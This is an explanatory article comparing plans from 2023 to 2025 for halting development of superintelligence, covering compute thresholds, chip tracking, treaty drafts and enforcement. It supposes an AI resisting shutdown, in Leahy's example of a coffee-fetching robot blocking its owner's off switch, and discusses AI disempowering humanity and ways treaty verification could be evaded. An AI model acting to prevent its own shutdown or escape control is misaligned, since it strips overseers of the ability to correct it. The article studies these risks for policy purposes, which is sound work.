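# Plans for surviving superintelligence from outside MIRI, 2023 to 2025

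## What are these survival plans, and who wrote them?

A survival plan is a document that states what must happen for humanity to survive superintelligence and proposes measures to bring it about. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans at general cognitive tasks. Several small organisations published such plans between 2023 and 2025. The plans all assume that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill or disempower everyone, and they set out what people would have to do to prevent that.

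The best-known plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers want an international halt to general AI development beyond a set level, with no fixed end date. The lesser-known plans from outside MIRI share most of its diagnosis and differ mainly on who may keep working during a halt and what should end it.

### The pause letter of March 2023

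The first plans followed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check.

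The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed early, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. He wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was concerned with the point at which AI becomes smarter than humans, and he thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold on the way there without anyone having calculated where it was. The letter also left open the practical questions of who would check compliance and what would happen after the six months. Much of the later planning is an attempt to answer those questions.

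Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht two months after the letter. Like the letter, PauseAI called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but without the six-month limit. The first detailed proposals appeared around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Miotti and Wasil (2023) addressed theirs, *Taking control*, to the governments attending.

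### What the plans take for granted

The most basic premise is that nobody knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers. The campaign group ControlAI says almost exactly this on its website. Connor Leahy, who runs the London company Conjecture, gave the reasoning in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers produced by a training process, not code that engineers write line by line. No one can tell from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer or what it will do in a new situation. The missing skill is what researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend.

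Leahy is concerned about systems that act in the world in pursuit of goals, rather than chatbots, whose worst result may be an offensive reply. More resources make almost any goal easier to reach, and being switched off makes almost any goal unreachable. His example is a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. If its owner reaches for the off button, the robot does better at its task by blocking the owner's hand, even if it has no malice or will to live, because it can't fetch coffee without power.

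This premise combines two claims of unequal strength. The first is that developers cannot yet guarantee the behaviour of far more capable systems, which they concede. Miotti and Wasil point out that Anthropic, a leading AI company, admitted in 2023 that it did not know what safeguards its most powerful future systems would need. The second claim, that such a system would destroy its makers, is an inference. Readers attacked it as soon as Leahy, Alfour and colleagues published their version in a long online document, the Compendium. One commenter on their announcement objected that a single driver controls a truck many times his size, that generals could overthrow their governments but mostly do not, and that current models respond to what an instruction means. Another replied that coups are rare because plotters struggle to coordinate before the police reach them. It is far from clear that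 thousands of copies of one program would have the same difficulty, but it is equally unclear that they would share a plot. In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) assume the risk of extinction rather than try to settle the matter, and ask what response would be adequate.

Developers are also racing one another. A company that stops alone loses ground and barely reduces the danger, because its rivals carry on. PauseAI (2024) applies the same reasoning to countries and concludes that a long pause has to be global. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, describes companies that know their systems could be highly dangerous but still cannot stop. Leahy and his co-authors put more weight on the belief among the people in charge that AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first.

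The two explanations predict different reactions to a rule that binds every company. Companies in a trap should welcome it, whereas true believers should fight it. There is recent evidence for both. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported calls for restraint from inside the laboratories. It also cites Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and critic of the industry, on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat several states' proposals for mandatory outside audits. Wanting somebody to slow the race evidently does not commit a company to supporting any particular law.

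This leads to the last premise, that voluntary commitments will not stop the race. Miotti and Wasil were writing about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when it finds them. They complained that companies following these policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and that nobody outside the company can enforce the policies. Their strongest point was that a company could set its policy aside if it judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk, which made the promise weakest during a race. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Such a policy may well be useful, but it does not bind OpenAI's competitors.

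The signatories of the 2023 letter had not fully accepted this premise. They asked the laboratories to act first and wanted governments to step in only if the laboratories did not, whereas the later plans start with governments.

### The authors and their connections

In 2022, Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, an alignment research start-up funded by venture capitalists. Leahy had earlier founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built openly available language models. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit in Britain and the United States, and is its chief executive. Its staff draft bills and lobby for them.

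Miotti wrote or co-wrote most of the early documents. He gave Conjecture as his affiliation on a proposal for a single international AI laboratory, written with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*), and again on the draft treaty. On *Taking control*, written with Akash Wasil, he listed both organisations. He then wrote *A Narrow Path* with ControlAI colleagues, two of whom posted it under the forum names given above. He also wrote the Compendium with Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, an early member of Conjecture's staff. One of the five commented under the announcement that several of them support *A Narrow Path*. Agreement among these five documents is therefore weak evidence of how widely other experts hold the same views, because the documents come largely from one circle of colleagues.

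The remaining authors are more independent, though they know one another. Anthony Aguirre is a co-founder and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues in his own name for closing the "gates" to the most general and autonomous kinds of AI while developing AI as a tool. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, wrote the most conditional of the plans, a treaty. According to its *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the group first presented the treaty in a TIME article and published the full paper, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a third author, a year later. They thank Tolga Bilge of ControlAI, among others, for advice.

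MIRI's nearest equivalent is a draft agreement between states. Scher (2025) presented the idea in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the text. Its four authors, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team.

### Degrees of pessimism

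Everyone on this list thinks the danger of catastrophe is serious enough that governments should intervene, but some are gloomier than others. Leahy said in 2023 that he expected the world to end through something like AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it sets its own sub-goals and carries them out. In the same conversation he called the control problem solvable, and guessed that the best physicists might solve it in about ten years if they gave up string theory for neural networks.

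By the time he and his co-authors wrote the Compendium, they suspected that there was not enough time. The Compendium says that coexistence with superintelligence would take Nobel-worthy breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and that current safety research is not on track. It still calls survival possible. When a reader asked how their advice would prevent extinction, one of the writers answered that whether humanity will survive is a question of fact, and not one they think about much.

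Miotti's writing has also become more pessimistic. In 2023 he and Wasil thought conditions were favourable for regulation because the public supported it, few companies could build the most advanced systems, and those systems could not yet cause extinction. In 2026, after Anthropic had announced a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system, he wrote in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that the technology was accelerating beyond anyone's ability to control it. Aguirre said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that humanity was "in a pretty bad spot", though his essay presents the outcome as one that governments can still choose.

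The Existential Risk Observatory differs most from MIRI on this point. Its proposed treaty would trigger a pause only once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable. This works only if the institutes can recognise the danger in time to act. Part of Yudkowsky's objection to the pause letter was that nobody can count on doing so.

### The terms in which the plans set their limits

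Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but these plans use the term inconsistently. Miotti's treaty defines it as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that surpass humans in most or all domains. Leahy and his co-authors introduce AGI as an intelligence that exceeds that of humans, and elsewhere as AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer. Aguirre uses it to mean AI that combines autonomy, generality and smarter-than-human intelligence. Hausenloy and his co-authors acknowledge that the term has no unified definition, which is a problem for anyone who wants to ban AGI by law.

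Partly for this reason, many of the plans regulate computation instead. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware works.

A commenter on the Compendium illustrated the difference with figures for training Llama-3-405B, a Meta model. Training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip delivered roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, for a total of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, the training run would take about 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days.

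A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or a rate of computation, above which a rule applies. The same commenter put GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ban on training runs above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed GPT-4 and stopped Llama-3-405B. A limit in FLOP/s would apply to a cluster of chips even before anyone trained a model on it. Hausenloy and colleagues favour regulating computation because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and because cloud companies already track large training runs. They admit that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that it becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

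An exit condition is what a plan says must be achieved before its restrictions end. The 2023 letter set only a minimum period. The Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. These conditions avoid an arbitrary date, but someone has to decide when they have been met.

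### The documents in order

Some of the dates are approximate. The Future of Life Institute's website dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, but Yudkowsky wrote on 29 March that it had come out that day. The Compendium appeared no later than 22 November 2024, when Leahy discussed it in the institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024).

| Date | Document | Authors |
|---|---|---|
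| March 2023 | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Future of Life Institute |
| October 2023 | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* | Hausenloy and colleagues |
| October 2023 | *Taking control* | Miotti and Wasil |
| November 2023 | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Miotti |
| November 2023, revised March 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre |
| 7 October 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues |
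| 9 October 2024 (version cited) | PauseAI Proposal | PauseAI |
| By 22 November 2024 | The Compendium | Leahy and colleagues |
| 2024 (article), 2025 (paper) | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Existential Risk Observatory |
| August 2025 (talk), full text later | MIRI's draft international agreement | Scher; Scher and colleagues |

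## What does MIRI say humanity must do to survive?

MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers know how to build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky called for it in his 2023 essay. By November 2025 his colleagues had turned his demand into a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with numerical limits on training and inspectors to check compliance.

### Yudkowsky's demands of March 2023

Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. In TIME he noted that AI research had taken more than 60 years to get as far as it had, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first critical attempt, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

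He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI, and would track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computation anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. The only exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and he was willing to drop that too if it complicated matters.

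On enforcement, he wrote that the allied countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. Some readers accused him of calling for violence. In notes added over the next two days, he denied proposing the first use of nuclear weapons and said he meant that the allies should accept some risk of the other side using them. He cited Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. But he agreed with critics that most treaties bind only their signatories and that his proposal was extraordinary, and he did not expect anyone to adopt it.

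This plan depends on the threat of force. Yudkowsky thought a scheme that every country had to join voluntarily would be hopeless, but that a coalition willing to act against outsiders could succeed without, say, Russia. MIRI's later documents keep this reasoning, though they put sanctions and diplomacy before any strike.

### An off switch before a halt

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda organized around four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop AI development and later use them. Under a "US National Project", the American government races ahead and takes control of AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because rival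 states threaten to wreck each other's projects.

The ratings below are the MIRI team's own judgements of the risks in each scenario. "Bad lock-in" means a bad political order that becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
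| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity stop AI development on demand. A Halt is the decision to use it to impose a global moratorium on the most advanced AI until the field has justified confidence that development can continue without catastrophe. The team thinks reaching that confidence could take decades of research.

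Separating the two makes the proposal easier to support. A government that doubts the extinction argument may still want the ability to monitor and restrict AI, for instance to keep it from terrorists. The team expects the Halt to be necessary because it considers the alternatives dangerous or unstable. It doubts that Light-Touch can last, since governments will step in once AI matters to their armed forces. Mutual sabotage works only while states can see and reach each other's projects, which is easier when training takes many thousands of chips. But the team also lists as a serious drawback that a Halt is "not a complete strategy", because it gives researchers time to work on alignment but no method for doing it.

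### The draft treaty of September 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters advise against building only an off switch and deciding later, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. They warn that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that the numbers in the draft are guesses.

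The draft defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The definition makes the treaty's aim clear, but no inspector could safely test whether an AI meets it. Under the draft, members would therefore assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI.

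A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the scheme. Each member state would have one vote in the agency's conference. An Executive Council of 15 states would make most decisions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would go to elected states. A technical secretariat would do the daily work.

### What changed in November 2025

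Scher and colleagues published their agreement two months later. They kept the definition of ASI and all the numerical limits, but replaced the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body takes over the secretariat's work, and either country can veto its decisions.

| Matter | September draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states | United States and China, which may admit others |
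| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Amendments | Any member can block one | The Executive Council alone decides |
| Training runs that need monitoring | May start if the agency stays silent for 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Restricted research | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods; all AI research beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
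| Monitoring of AI researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Chip production | No cap on output | The Executive Council may cap annual output |

Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who holds power, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. But every other member accepts limits it can't vote on. To bring those countries in, the researchers rely on persuasion, shared access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions.

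The new voting rule also weakens one of the checks. Members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and if the council orders it, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The September draft let a majority of the council order an inspection, but the November version requires consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country could still use its intelligence services, and would no doubt draw conclusions from the refusal, but it could not inspect the site.

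### Limits on training

The agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also wanted to leave room for algorithms to improve. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have.

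The agreement allows existing models to stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have released many of them openly, so no government could recall them. The agreement instead limits post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10²³ FLOP.

Anyone may freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead under supervision. The developer must hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body can pause the run if it finds something worrying. It can also exempt specific activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects.

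### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members must register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it into a declared facility, unless it is already in one that inspectors can monitor. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners keep their chips and may use them remotely.

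The limit of 16 chips comes from calculating how long training would take. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision that training can use. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An unregistered cluster of the permitted size could therefore do small experiments, but a banned run would be impractically slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would finish the 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours.

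MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from 2026, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory anywhere in the coalition would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector before training a single model for much more than a week.

Large data centres are easy to find. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with tens of thousands needs transmission lines that satellites can see. To find smaller clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews, informants and sting operations. Smuggling makes chips harder to track, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already been smuggled into China.

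Their timetable has a gap. The agreement gives members 120 days to register everything, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. By the appendix's figures, a hidden cluster of 100 could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of the banned range, in 117 days. A run of that size should not be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, but the margin of safety would shrink as algorithms improved.

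Inspectors would then check what the registered chips are doing. Running a finished model, known as inference, would remain legal, but training above the limits would not. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can restrict a cluster to inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. If they could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

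### Limits on research

A cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the agreement also restricts research into new methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across scattered sites. The Technical Body would classify each line of research as controlled (subject to monitoring) or banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal.

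Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part but consider it unavoidable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, so intelligence services could follow a large share of them. Verification would rely on interviews, auditors placed inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers.

Restricting research looks like the least enforceable part of the plan. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but the researchers acknowledge that a new idea may take only a few people and ordinary computers. They expect the law to work largely by driving the research out of respectable careers, which is plausible for most scientists but less so for a team working secretly for its own government.

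### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

In a later post, MIRI's team said that countries refusing to join the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could ban imports of AI services from these countries, whose existing chips would wear out. Countries that join could use the coalition's supervised computing, and poorer ones would get technical help and help paying the costs.

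If a country or group tries to build ASI, any member may take "protective actions". These should normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. The attacker must publicly state its target and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory. Other members agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action, but a member with credible evidence doesn't need its permission before acting.

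The same rules apply to a country that leaves. It must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. These rules might work against a small state, although Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. The researchers mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

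### Getting there and getting out

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call hypothetical:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
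3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

MIRI wants to ban superintelligence now, but its plan is a postponement, potentially of decades, that ends with humanity building it. This last stage is easy to overlook because MIRI is known for saying "shut it down".

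The agreement has no end date and no exit condition. The accompanying report suggests what might justify lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Scher and colleagues do not say how many years of success would be enough or whose agreement would make a consensus. In practice the Executive Council would decide, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt, and the two together could end it at any time.

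One objection to such a long pause is that AI systems might soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Developers would also have to trust the systems' work before they knew how to align those systems. Scher and colleagues concede that a very cautious version of this approach might work, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They also think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

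### What MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and imposing costs on financial markets. They also accept that a government could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This comparison is less decisive than it sounds because it assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which Scher and colleagues do not expect present methods to produce.

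They believed in November 2025 that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. A new kind of AI that needed far fewer chips could make it fail. So could models that improve mainly by using more computation when they run, because the limits apply to training. The draft also depends on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. If that stopped being true, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask their models to do, which would be far more intrusive and perhaps impossible. In April 2026 MIRI's team took up another weakness, which is that training could be spread covertly across many sites.

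The peer-reviewed version, which Scher and colleagues published in July 2026, keeps the same thresholds, caveats and conditions for lifting the restrictions, and repeats that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI replies in its 2026 summary that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a surge of public support changes their minds. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence that China is willing to engage on global AI governance. But the agreement requires both governments to stop training, which is a much bigger commitment than talking about governance.

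## What did the first plans of 2023 propose?

Miotti and his co-authors proposed a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in three papers from around the time of the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, two years before MIRI's researchers proposed the same limit. Miotti and Wasil wrote recommendations for the governments attending the summit, Miotti drafted a treaty, and Hausenloy and colleagues designed an international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). The main difference from MIRI's plan is that MAGIC alone could train above the limit.

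### Advice to the governments at the summit

Miotti and Wasil proposed regulating AI development by the amount of computation it uses. Below a "danger threshold", developers would carry on as before. Between that and a higher "moratorium threshold", they would need a regulator's approval. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC would be allowed to develop AI.

To win approval, a developer would have to give positive evidence that its system was safe, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must. Miotti and Wasil did not think tests for dangerous abilities were enough, because nobody has a complete list of abilities to test for and developers keep discovering new ones after release. They suggested that a developer might show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than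 $100,000.

Miotti and Wasil also admit that experts do not know how to produce such evidence. A regulator who took the rule seriously would therefore have to refuse almost every application, so the middle tier would effectively be banned too. Their description of that tier as room for commercial development seems optimistic.

Their other main proposal is a "kill switch", a set of procedures for stopping AI development in an emergency. A small government team would monitor the largest projects and keep a direct line to the companies' executives. If the team judged the risk too high, it would order the developer or its cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. The government would hold a drill every few months. In one example, officials imagine that a new trick lets ChatGPT users commit dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to take the service offline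 for a few minutes. This is the most practical idea in the paper, since a single country could try it without a treaty and would quickly learn whether it worked.

The argument for the 10²⁴ FLOP figure is weaker. Miotti and Wasil cite an old forecast that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's score in the top tenth on the American bar exam, and predictions of AGI within a few years. These are reasons to set a limit soon, but they don't support any particular number. Miotti and Wasil put ChatGPT at around 10²⁴ FLOP and note that most AI development needs far less. They also warn twice that a threshold set too low would let others build AGI, but they must mean too high.

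They wanted the United States or Britain to impose a national cap at once. A second summit would consider the treaty six months after the first, and most major AI powers would sign it within a year, by November 2024. In October 2024, Miotti and his ControlAI colleagues published a new plan instead.

### The treaty, article by article

Miotti's draft treaty has fourteen articles and draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft carries only his name, but the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists Wasil as a co-author.

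Article II sets the main limits, a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, including by their armed forces. There is no exception for existing models. By one estimate, GPT-4 was already 20 times over the Moratorium Threshold, so members would have had to make it illegal even to keep a copy. MIRI's later agreement avoids this problem by leaving existing models in use.

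The Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP is low. By the figures that MIRI's team later used, a cluster of 16 H100 chips would reach it in about 17 hours. Developers between the two thresholds would have to show that they were following suitable rules, such as information security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Companies could meet these conditions, but they could not provide the proof of safety that Miotti and Wasil's recommendations demanded.

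The definitions in Article I count only operations at 32-bit precision, but developers can train large models at lower precision. A company could therefore argue that most of its computation did not count towards the limit.

Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they take, which would matter if somebody found a way to build them with much less computation. But the treaty defines human-level AI loosely, and Miotti and Wasil were already citing GPT-4's exam results as evidence of human-level performance, so governments could have argued for years about whether the ban already applied.

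Article III deals with algorithmic progress, which lets developers achieve the same capabilities with less computation. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti expected them to lower it, but his text includes no rate of reduction or voting rule.

Under Article IV, each state would prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly. The state would have to show that it could halt a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the Moratorium Threshold, or cut off access to a dangerous model.

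For monitoring, Article V relies on states to report "large concentrations" of advanced chips, a term it does not define. The reports would have to be detailed enough for others to verify them and to detect secret sites. States would still have to negotiate the rules for letting independent inspectors into their territory. MIRI's team later supplied many of these missing details with its 16-chip limit and 24-hour inspections.

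Article VI commits members to talks on an international agency, which would check compliance, adjust both thresholds and research how to control highly powerful AI. Under the same article, the Moratorium Threshold "may be lifted" if the agency obtains compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would therefore judge its own research, and would gain the right to build the technology if it judged the results favourably. The draft does not provide for a separate body of reviewers, which would be an obvious safeguard.

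Most of the remaining articles are promises to cooperate. Members would share the benefits of safe AI, set up a hotline between leaders, protect whistleblowers and negotiate to prevent an arms race. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither had a frontier laboratory. Any member could leave with six months' notice.

Enforcement is the treaty's weakest part. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty has no penalties of its own, and members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Miotti offered the text as a template, and it is best read as one, because the ban is specific but most of the enforcement provisions commit members to further talks.

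### A single laboratory for the world

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that only MAGIC could do AI research beyond a set level of capability or train models above a computing limit. They too suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger training runs. They would also keep a register of AI chips and block exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that did not join or that broke the rules.

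MAGIC would start with models at about the level of GPT-4. Its researchers would try to build equally capable systems that they could prove safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Safer designs might be slower to develop and less useful, but a laboratory without competitors could accept these drawbacks, while companies in a race would not.

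Security would be extremely strict. Staff would work on computers with no internet connection, in separate groups that knew little of one another's work. They would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. The example is awkward because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union while working on the project. A leak of MAGIC's research could be damaging even if nobody stole a model. If its researchers found a way to get the same ability out of smaller models, an outsider who learned the method could apply it to the largest existing models and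 make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

The United States and China could lead the consortium with an initial group of supporters, but every country would have the right to join. Joining would not guarantee a place in the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues would rather have many countries comply with the moratorium and a smaller number of vetted scientists do the advanced work. They also consider replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, because one centre might produce fewer ideas, although a network would be harder to secure.

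MAGIC would first produce narrow AI for science and medicine. Every member could have its discoveries, since they cost almost nothing to copy. If the researchers later built safe general-purpose systems, these could automate a large share of human work, and members would divide the gains "equitably". Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for this division, although governments would fight hardest over it. They also don't address whether governments would agree to a moratorium, and they offer MAGIC as one of several possible arrangements.

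### Should any laboratory be exempt?

The best argument for an exempt laboratory is that somebody has to do the research that would allow the ban to end. A laboratory without rivals can take its time, and it can abandon a promising system without handing the lead to a competitor. Countries would also have less reason to cheat if they could expect a share of the results. Under a ban with no exemption, the only reward for complying is safety, and countries that cheat are just as safe as long as nobody succeeds in building superintelligence.

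Opponents answer that if nobody can control a system, it does not matter who builds it. Locked doors and background checks protect MAGIC from thieves and spies, but they do not help it control its models. Opponents also see no good place to set the limit. If it is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is any higher, even MAGIC cannot be sure that crossing it is safe. They also argue that a ban on everyone is a simpler rule to defend than a ban that exempts MAGIC.

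Both sides' arguments about cheating are weaker than they seem. An exempt laboratory gives members a reason to stay, but it also creates something worth stealing. A country with no scientists in the inner circle would also have to trust what the others said about the work there.

I would not expect this argument about incentives to settle the matter in any case.

The dispute depends on whether MAGIC's researchers could determine what a system will be able to do before they train it. If they could, competition would be the main danger, and a laboratory free to stop would be much safer than a company in a race. Otherwise, the first sign of danger might be the disaster itself, no matter who ran the laboratory.

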